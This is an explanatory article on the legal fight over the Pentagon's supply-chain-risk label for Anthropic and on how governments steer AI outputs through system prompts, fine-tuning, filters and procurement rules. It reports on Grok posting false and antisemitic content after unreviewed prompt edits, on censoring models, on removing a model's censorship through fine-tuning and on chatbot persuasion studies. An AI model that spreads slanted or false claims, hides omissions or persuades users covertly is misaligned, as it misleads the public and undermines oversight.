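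Courts usually apply a test more lenient to the government when it punishes a contractor's speech by ending a contract. Lin held that this test did not apply because officials had used powers no customer has, barring Anthropic from every federal agency and trying to stop private companies from dealing with it. She added that Anthropic would win even under the lenient test, since nobody had explained how banning Claude at a housing agency protected military systems. At the hearing she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

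On due process, Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before designating it. Reputational damage alone does not trigger this right, but it does when combined with the loss of a legal status, and Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. Lin relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. In that case, the Pentagon had put a maker of laser sensors on a public list of "Chinese military companies" before giving it a proper chance to answer.

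Given a chance to respond, Anthropic could have answered Michael's main fear, that it would interfere with Claude during an operation, by explaining that it has no access to a model after delivery. Lin reasoned that the later worry about tampering with future models was not an emergency either, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model.

She then held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. The statute is about covert acts by an adversary, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in a contract. Michael had written that the restrictions gave the company an "operational veto" and that this met the legal definition. In Lin's view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". If it did, the definition would barely limit the secretary.

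The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth stated in his findings that no less intrusive measure was available, but he discussed no alternatives there or in his six identical letters to congressional committees. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The government answered that this would not have kept Claude out of subcontractors' work, but Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memorandum.

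Under the department's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment. Michael, who ran research and engineering, said a reorganisation had given his office the job, but Lin found no evidence that anyone had changed the regulation. The government called these mistakes harmless. Lin disagreed, because fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind or led Congress to object.

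Finally, Lin found the designation arbitrary, meaning the department had not given a genuine, reasoned explanation for it. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 17 he told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. Lin treated Michael's "very close" email of March 4 as further evidence that the stated reason was a pretext, but said she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

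Anthropic won two related claims. One concerned Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government no longer defended. In the other, Lin ruled against nine agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, for ending their use of Claude on the president's instructions. Five other agencies, including NASA, won on that claim because the evidence did not show that they had made a final decision.

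Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no authority to issue the order. Lin found that the company had mentioned the relevant purchasing laws only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. The loss made little practical difference, because she also ruled that agencies could not carry out an order that punished speech. But her decision does not settle whether a president may tell every agency to drop a supplier for a lawful reason, such as poor security.

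### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit first decided who should bear the harm while the case was pending. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed the harm to Anthropic against what they called "judicial management" of how the department obtains vital AI technology "during an active military conflict", as quoted by MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), their order described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the exclusion. That description was already closer to the government's account than to Lin's.

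By the May 19 hearing, the judges were divided. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas and Rao asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said of Claude. Henderson called the decision a "spectacular overreach".

On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas's opinion, which Rao joined, held that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems, whether the Pentagon or its contractors had put it there, presented a risk that the statute covers. Katsas relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks.

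That reasoning fits section 4713 much better than section 3252. An official can fear that "any person" might "manipulate" how a product works without calling that person an enemy. Anthropic complained that the majority's rule gives the secretary power over every contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

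Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it. "Otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious functions, so it may well mean something similarly hostile. But Congress could have copied the older statute in 2018, and it chose "any person" instead of "adversary". That is good evidence that it wanted to cover more people, though weaker evidence that it wanted to cover a supplier's openly stated limits.

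The majority also accepted that the case was urgent enough for the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic immediately (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The Pentagon later reconsidered its decision and told Anthropic the result by June 4. That month the court added a second petition from the company to the case, and in September it denied both petitions.

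Anthropic lost its constitutional arguments too. On the First Amendment, Reason's headline, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), attributes the exclusion to the company's refusal to accept contract terms, not its speech.

Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. That would have been a reason to side with the Pentagon, so the summary very probably omits the word "not" by mistake. If she did argue that Anthropic fell outside the definition, she shared Lin's basic objection, although the two judges were reading different definitions.

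### How much of the split comes from the statutes?

The statutes' different wording explains much of the courts' disagreement over what counts as a risk. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic could be an "adversary", and the D.C. Circuit did not. The statutes also help explain why the courts differed on procedure, because section 4713 expressly lets an agency act first in an emergency.

They explain less about how the judges treated the evidence. Both statutes require a finding that no less intrusive measure would work. Lin found no discussion of alternatives behind Hegseth's finding, whereas the D.C. Circuit let his exclusion stand, possibly because the Pentagon had reconsidered the section 4713 exclusion in the spring and so had a second chance to explain its decision.

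The two courts judged different sets of actions, although the First Amendment is the same whichever statute an official uses. Lin considered the president's order, Hegseth's post and the designation together. The insults and the attempt to cut Anthropic off from private customers made the whole campaign look like punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain, which looks more like a customer's choice. A judge could think both that the wider campaign was retaliation and that the Pentagon would have removed Claude from its own systems anyway.

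Even so, the judges disagreed about Hegseth's motive, although he decided on both designations on the same day and gave largely the same reasons for them. They seem to have disagreed mostly because they differed in how far they deferred to the government. The government's case against Anthropic rested on distrust, so Lin asked what the distrust was based on, found that it was mostly Anthropic's public criticism, and concluded that the government was punishing speech. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao suggested that an unpredictable product and the department's distrust of its supplier were enough to justify designating the company.

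A sensible argument for the second approach is that judges know much less than the Pentagon about how it uses AI in war, and that wrongly keeping a dangerous supplier could lead to deaths, while wrongly excluding a safe one mostly costs money. But an official who wants to punish a critic can always say that the criticism destroyed trust, so a retaliation claim will rarely succeed if the court accepts distrust without asking where it came from. Lin relied on this point on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court deferred to the government's judgement about terrorism but said that judges must still decide what the First Amendment means.

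AFPI, which supports the government, agreed with part of Lin's decision. In its response, it accepted that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", but objected that she had discounted what the military must be able to demand from a supplier it depends on.

The Washington ruling is hardest to defend on urgency. The ordinary process would have given Anthropic 30 days to respond, yet the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. It could probably have spent the first month of that period considering the company's response. Officials could reply that without an immediate exclusion, contractors could have built Claude into anything new, making its eventual removal harder. But the department could simply have stopped its own purchases. The majority may also have given weight to the active conflict that the court had mentioned in April.

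### What each order allows now

Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal acts. A district judge in California cannot set aside a section 4713 exclusion, and the D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from California.

Under Lin's judgment, civilian agencies may buy Claude and may not refuse it because of the president's order, though they can still choose another product for ordinary reasons. Military suppliers may use Claude in their other business. The judgment does not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could lawfully end its own contracts with Anthropic.

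The exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them. Section 4713 covers most kinds of information technology, so it reaches nearly everything the cancelled designation had covered and a good deal more. Lin's decision on section 3252 therefore did little to restore Anthropic's military business. Her other holdings helped the company much more because they protected its sales to civilian agencies and to contractors' private operations.

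On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before the same three judges or the full court. Full appeals courts seldom agree to rehear cases. Anthropic argued that the case raises questions of exceptional importance and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions, including Lin's. The conflict with Lin's decision carries little weight by itself, because appeals judges do not have to follow a district judge's rulings.

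By November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse predicted that day that it probably would, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a court that rehears a case can still reach the same result. A rehearing order would normally set aside the September judgment, but the Pentagon's exclusion would remain in force unless the judges also suspended it.

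The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, on April 2, but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order. The two sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. That ruling came in September, after Lin's final judgment in August had replaced the temporary March order. An appeal against the March order alone would therefore no longer achieve much. To restore the section 3252 designation, the government would have to overturn the August judgment. The Ninth Circuit has not announced a decision on either the order or the judgment.

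If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin's First Amendment ruling while the September decision stood, two appeals courts would disagree about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The Supreme Court often takes cases to settle such disagreements, but it might find this one less suitable because the justices could attribute the different results to the two statutes or to the wider range of actions that Lin reviewed.

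### The next contractor that refuses a term

Suppose a company sells drone footage analysis software to the Pentagon under a contract that forbids using the software to identify protesters in the United States. If the Pentagon asked the company to drop the restriction and it refused, both courts would let the Pentagon buy from someone else.

If Hegseth wanted to go further, he would have good reason to use section 4713. It covers more products, it does not require him to identify an adversary, and any challenge would go to the court that has already ruled for him. The September decision binds later panels of that court unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it, while Lin's decision, like any district judge's, does not bind other judges. An official who can choose the statute can therefore avoid much of what Anthropic won in California.

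The company could try to distinguish its case from Anthropic's. It has put a contractual limit on a customer, but unlike Anthropic it might not have trained its software to refuse anything, so it would be harder to argue that the company manipulates how the product works. A company whose product enforces the limit would be in a weaker position, even if it disclosed the limit to everyone and other customers wanted it. Oddly, a supplier may therefore be legally safer with a promise that the Pentagon could break unnoticed than with a safeguard that works.

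Technology companies have reacted badly to this uncertainty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), one of the four groups behind the TechNet brief, expressed concern on the day of the ruling (Jones, 2026, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*). A week later, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argued that the decision widened what counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

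These groups represent companies that want more bargaining power with the Pentagon, so they have an incentive to describe the ruling broadly. The majority's decision concerned a supplier whose unusually opaque product the military used in classified systems during a conflict. A later panel could reasonably decline to extend it to an office software maker that insisted on its standard terms.

Lin's ruling still gives officials reasons for restraint. The government's own public statements hurt it most in her court, along with orders that covered agencies and companies far removed from combat. An official who learned from this would say nothing on social media, limit the exclusion to military systems, and write a memorandum about testing and reliability without mentioning the press. This would spare the targeted company some of the damage Anthropic suffered. It would also make an improper motive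 much harder to prove, as AT&T found when it lacked the records to show one.

The contractor must also decide whether to object publicly. If it refuses quietly, it may have no speech to base a retaliation claim on. If it explains its refusal publicly, it gains that claim, but officials may cite the publicity as a reason for distrust, as Michael did. The D.C. Circuit's view that Anthropic was excluded because it refused terms makes speaking out less useful as legal protection, although a contractor might still do it for its staff and customers.

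The time a court takes to rule matters as much as the law. Lin blocked the orders 17 days after Anthropic sued. In Washington, Anthropic waited 200 days for a decision, with the exclusion in force throughout, and then lost. A smaller company that depended on military sales might not have survived that long, even with a good case.

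## How can a government shape what AI systems say and do?

The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use of Claude and showed little interest in what the model told the public. Other US officials, and officials in China and India, have tried to influence chatbots' answers through purchasing rules, consumer law and approval before release.

### Three political uses

An official may want a public chatbot to describe a war, a tax or an opponent in terms that favour the official. The official would need help from the developer, or from a company that runs its model, because nobody else can change what every user sees. How much such answers would change people's opinions is a separate question.

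Officials can also use the government's own AI systems against opponents, or to justify decisions. News reports in March 2025 described a State Department programme that used AI to search foreign students' social media for posts that appeared to support Hamas, so that officials could revoke their visas. Governments have long vetted visa holders, but AI lets them read far more of what people post. According to court filings, staff from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, asked ChatGPT the same year whether humanities grants, as described, related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and used its answers to help decide which grants to cancel. Using a chatbot's answers this way can make a political decision look clerical. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans covered some uses of this kind.

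A model may also refuse to discuss a subject, or leave parts of it out. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. Someone who asks for a list of a country's main political parties may never realise that one is missing.

A government may want AI systems to refuse more of the public's requests and fewer of its own. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a contract clause that would have forbidden an AI system to refuse an agency's request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), stated that vendors would not have to retrain a model to comply. The clause would have been useful to an agency that wanted to compile files on its critics, but also to one whose chatbot kept refusing to summarise crime reports.

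### Where someone can intervene

| Route | Time and cost | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months, and often many millions of dollars for a large model | Almost nothing, unless the developer publishes the data |
| Fine-tuning | Days or weeks, and sometimes only hundreds of dollars | Only the change in the model's answers |
| System prompt | Minutes, at almost no cost | The text, if the provider publishes it or a user extracts it |
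| Search sources | Hours or days | The pages a model cites, but not the ones it never consulted |
| Output filter | Days to build, minutes to adjust | A refusal or a vanishing answer, but rarely a quiet rewrite |

A large model first learns to predict text from trillions of words, so opinions that are common in that text tend to become its defaults. A developer can remove some sources and give others more weight, but this is a slow and imprecise way to change one answer. A government that controls its press can influence models more easily, through what that press publishes. Waight and colleagues, in *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), found material from Chinese state media in a widely used public training dataset. They also found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, which Chinese officials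 may have achieved without contacting any developers.

Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples or ratings. In 2023 the researcher David Rozado spent less than $300 fine-tuning an OpenAI model to give right-wing answers. Fine-tuning can also undo a slant. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, of its R1 model. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that R1 avoided, trained it on some 40,000 questions related to them, and released a version that answers questions about them.

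The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Changing it does not alter the model's weights, so a provider can add a sentence and delete it the same day.

Many chatbots also search the web and base their answers on what they find. The provider can block some sites or favour others. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, from Musk's xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before giving an opinion on Israel and the Palestinians. xAI called this unintended and changed the system prompt. Outsiders can also publish pages for chatbots to find. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in 33 per cent of its tests. Alyukov and colleagues, in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), found a rate of only 5 per cent, and attributed the false answers more to a shortage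 of reliable pages about the claims than to deliberate manipulation.

An output filter is a separate program that checks the question or the draft answer. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's app watched it begin answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and then erase them. People who ran DeepSeek's R1 model on their own computers avoided this filter, but the model's training still made it less likely to answer.

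### Grok's instructions in 2025

xAI's troubles with Grok show how quickly a change to a model's instructions can affect the public. In February 2025 the chatbot's system prompt briefly told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

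At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI also called this change unauthorised. According to Neowin, the person responsible had bypassed the company's review process, but xAI did not identify them. The company promised tighter reviews and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

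Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI removed the instruction the following Tuesday, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

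Because xAI had published the prompt, reporters could find the new sentence within days. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI later blamed a software update instead, saying that on the night of July 7 it had accidentally restored some old instructions, and that it stayed live for 16 hours. If that is right, the published prompt did not contain everything Grok was following, and publishing prompts is a weaker safeguard than it looks.

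All these changes came from inside xAI, and there is no public evidence that any government asked for them. They are still relevant to government pressure, because an official would need to persuade only one person with access to the prompt. Editing the prompt has limited effect, however. That July, Musk complained in a post reproduced by the technology site Maginative that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics this way, but that "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model.

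### The order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Federal Register, 2025).

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
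- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be nonpartisan and must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order lets a vendor meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. On paper, an agency could therefore buy a model with an obvious political slant as long as the vendor had been open about it.

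In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), took effect immediately for new purchases and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. It expires after two years unless the budget director extends it. The guidance restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It exempts national-security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.

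Every vendor must supply at least four things:

1. its acceptable use policy
2. a summary of the model's training, risks and test results
3. guides for users
4. a way to report answers that break the principles

Agencies can ask for more information when the planned use warrants it, especially for chatbots that serve the public. They can request the system prompt, details of what the filters block, and results from political-bias tests, such as those that pair prompts from opposing sides. They can also ask about any training done abroad and any change made to satisfy a foreign government, but they should avoid demanding the model's weights.

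Merve Hickok, who leads an AI policy group, found these requirements too weak, objecting in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that vendors largely evaluate themselves, that the required detail of their summaries is unspecified, and that complaints may go only to the vendor. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", or before extending them. Most of the leading developers already had contracts by then.

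### From principle to contract

GSA revised its clause twice in 2026. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared the first two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, and Will (2026) described the final text for FedScoop in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
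| Vendor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | "Ensure" that it does | Make "reasonable efforts" to have it answer factual questions accurately and objectively |
| Ideology | Bans slanting answers towards dogmas and names DEI as one | Bans slanting towards any "ideological dogma", and lists routes such as training data and system prompts | Drops the ban, but lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
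| Vendor's cost if the government ends the contract for a breach | Reasonable costs of removing the system | The same, up to a limit set by GSA's contracting officer | No more than 25 per cent of the affected order |

The March draft was stricter than the president's order in one respect, because it banned built-in partisan judgements even when a user could see them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still had major objections to the June version, including to its "unbiased AI principles". The final clause took effect on October 19. It applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A formal rulemaking will follow.

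The Pentagon issued its own guidance on October 20. It gives purchasing staff standard wording that they can adapt to the risk of each system (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The White House's directives are mandatory.

Enforcement has been much less visible than the drafting. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told senators that the consequences of selling the government a model that was not truth-seeking were "pretty harsh". But Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had taken no action to apply them. Her group and others had complained to the budget office that Grok broke the order, citing its claims about South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the number of people killed in the Holocaust. Agencies kept expanding their use of Grok, including on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Officials might reply that Grok's posts on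 X do not prove how the government's version behaves. The public cannot check, because the government has not published its test results. Trump called Anthropic "woke" when he ordered agencies to drop it, but officials relied on supply-chain laws rather than this order.

### Do the rules stop at the government's copy?

Formally, the rules cover only what the government buys. Trump's order acknowledges that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. But at the signing, Trump encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) warned that the rules could affect the whole industry because the government buys so much.

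The effect on users outside the federal government depends largely on how a developer complies. The developer can give federal users a separate system prompt or filter at little expense, without changing the public version. But if officials object to something the model learned in training, the developer must either maintain a second model or change the one everybody uses. The final GSA clause covers how vendors "design, train, and configure" a model, so it could apply to training.

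Federal contracts can bring in almost no revenue. In September 2025 xAI agreed to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and OpenAI charged $1. At these prices, developers mainly gain a foothold in government and goodwill. Even when a contract brings in little money, a finding that the developer's model was politically biased could worry its other customers.

### Who decides what is neutral?

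Supporters of the order can fairly argue that a government should not pay for a tool that misleads its own staff. Developers had also introduced political slants before Trump's order. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers and the Pope, when users asked for pictures. Google's Gemini did this in February 2024 because its developers had tried to diversify the people in its images without allowing for cases where that was plainly wrong. Google apologised and suspended the feature. The order also lets vendors comply in different ways. Under the First Amendment distinction described earlier, a condition on the product being sold is much easier to defend than one on what the vendor tells everyone else.

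The main objection is that officials decide which views count as ideological. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts behind DEI, which it calls a destructive ideology. Researchers disagree about how to measure both. A model that accurately described their work could satisfy the truth-seeking principle but violate the neutrality principle, at least as some officials would read it. A Brookings commentary questioned what a ban on "ideological dogmas" would mean in practice.

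GSA removed most of this language from its final clause, and Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, responded "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation still worried that "unsolicited ideological content" could become code for whatever officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left "a little bit of room" to force a vendor's hand, but much less than the drafts had.

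Secret tests would make the problem worse. Under the June draft, the government could test a model at any time and had to reveal its questions only if it used the results against the vendor. The trade association ACT (2026) asked for a description of the tests when a contract is signed, and for time to fix a failure. The government has a good reason to keep its questions secret, since a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. But a vendor that doesn't know what will offend an official may have its model avoid political subjects altogether.

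### Complaints about chatbots' answers

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after several of their chatbots put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the companies were deceiving consumers by presenting such answers as neutral, and asked for internal records on how they shape the answers. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly refused to produce a ranking.

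Consumer law applies to false claims about a product, but a ranking like this is an opinion that the user asked for. Bailey's position was also awkward because Missouri and other states had sued the Biden administration in *Murthy* for pressing platforms over their content. The February 2025 change to Grok would have been a better subject for a consumer-protection case, because Musk had promoted Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" while its instructions told it to ignore certain criticism of him and the president.

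A politician can have a stronger complaint when a model invents facts than when it makes a judgement, such as the one about a president that Bailey challenged. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn told Google that Gemma, one of its smaller models, had made up a sexual-assault allegation against her, and asked the company to correct it. Google withdrew Gemma from its public testing site, though developers could still use it.

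Trump pursued another deception theory in an order of December 11, 2025. He told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs". Under this theory, a developer that changes a true answer to satisfy a state is deceiving its users. The order cited Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination as an example, on the grounds that it might force models to give false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups. Colorado could answer that a company can correct an unfair hiring model without making its outputs false. An FTC policy statement would not bind the courts, and a judge would still have to decide whether the original output was true. Applied consistently, the theory would also cover a developer that secretly changed a truthful answer to please a federal official.

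### China's approval before release

Chinese officials can keep a chatbot from the public until they approve it. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so a company that uses a model only internally is exempt. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator.

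A technical standard issued in February 2024 set numerical thresholds for these rules. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values, and most of the others concern discrimination, commercial misconduct and people's rights. Providers must not train on a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample of it is illegal or harmful. They must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second.

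The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse everything political. It has to teach the model acceptable answers. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials also tested companies' models with questions of their own. Testing before release lets officials decide what a model may say about the Communist Party, though they can also defend it as a way to catch fraud and discrimination.

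Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent for OpenAI's and Meta's models. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The Chinese models refused more often than the American ones even in English, which suggests that censored Chinese-language training text does not fully explain the difference. The developers' choices probably matter too, although a study of outputs cannot show which choices officials required.

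In September 2025 the American government's AI testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The result agrees with Pan and Xu's, but it came from a government that wants other countries to buy American AI.

### India's advisory

India's government tried to require permission after a single answer from Gemini embarrassed it. In February 2024 a user asked the chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. It replied that some experts had described his policies that way, but was more cautious when asked about Trump. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, said the answer about Modi broke Indian internet rules.

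On March 1, 2024, India's IT ministry advised platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indians. It also told them not to let AI threaten the integrity of elections. A national election was due within weeks, so officials had reason to worry about false information. Lawyers doubted that the ministry had the power to require permission through an advisory, which is not legislation. Startups protested, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the deputy IT minister, said the advisory was aimed only at large platforms. On March 15 the ministry dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label unreliable outputs instead.

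By then Google had restricted what Gemini would say about elections in India. In December 2023 it had announced similar limits for the American election, so the advisory may not have been the reason. Refusing to discuss elections still suited both sides, because it spared the government another insulting answer and Google another complaint.

### Measuring a political slant

To enforce neutrality, an official needs a way to measure it. Early researchers often gave models multiple-choice political questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model could answer differently when forced to choose from a list than when free to write. People also seldom ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires. For *IssueBench* (2025), Röttger and colleagues built 2.49 million prompts on 212 political issues, based on the kinds of writing help that real users request. They found similar slants across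 ten models. On the issues where they compared the models with voters, the models were closer to Democratic than Republican voters' opinions.

Ordinary readers can also judge the answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and both Democrats and Republicans perceived this slant. This is good evidence for the supporters of Trump's order. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant that respondents saw.

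Developers have designed their own tests. In November 2025 Anthropic published results from 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair making the same request from opposite political positions. It used Claude to grade whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models 95 and 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. OpenAI had estimated a month earlier that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed political bias. That estimate covered all of ChatGPT's traffic, most of which is not political. If 1 per cent of answers were political and 1 per cent of those were biased, the overall rate would be 0.01 per cent.

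These results can all be right because the tests measure different things. A model may write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one when asked for its own view. Readers may also perceive bias in a true answer. If most of one party's voters believe a false claim about an election, a model that rejects the claim will look slanted to them. An official can then fail the model for bias if it rejects the claim, or for inaccuracy if it endorses it, depending on which principle they apply.

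The choice of questions matters just as much. Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 refused about 85 per cent of 1,360 prompts, more than twice the rate Pan and Xu found. Promptfoo wrote its prompts about subjects that the Chinese government censors, and it counted stock pro-government replies as refusals.

Researchers can detect a change in one model more easily than they can agree on what counts as neutral. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot a fresh sample of 500 political questions each month, and it normally refuses to answer 10 per cent of them. Chance alone will usually change the refusal rate by no more than about 4 percentage points from one month to the next. A jump to 16 per cent would therefore be worth investigating, but the researcher would still need the developer's records to learn whether an official had asked for the change.

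## How much could politically steered AI change what people believe?

A chatbot that sets out to persuade people can move their opinions by several points on a 100-point scale in about ten minutes, but most of the shift fades within months. It is much less clear how a slanted chatbot affects people who are using it for something else, as they would be if a government quietly changed a popular model's answers.

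### Two large studies

Two large studies of persuasion by chatbots appeared in late 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the *Science* study, reports on 76,977 British adults who were paid to talk with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. The leading commercial models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

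*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the *Nature* election study by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and about a third of that shift remained a month later. But in Massachusetts, where the model argued about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits.

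The most likely reason for the difference is that most Americans had held an opinion of Trump for years, while few had thought much about psychedelic drugs. If so, a slanted chatbot would have the most influence on views on local ballot measures, minor candidates and foreign conflicts, which people know little about.

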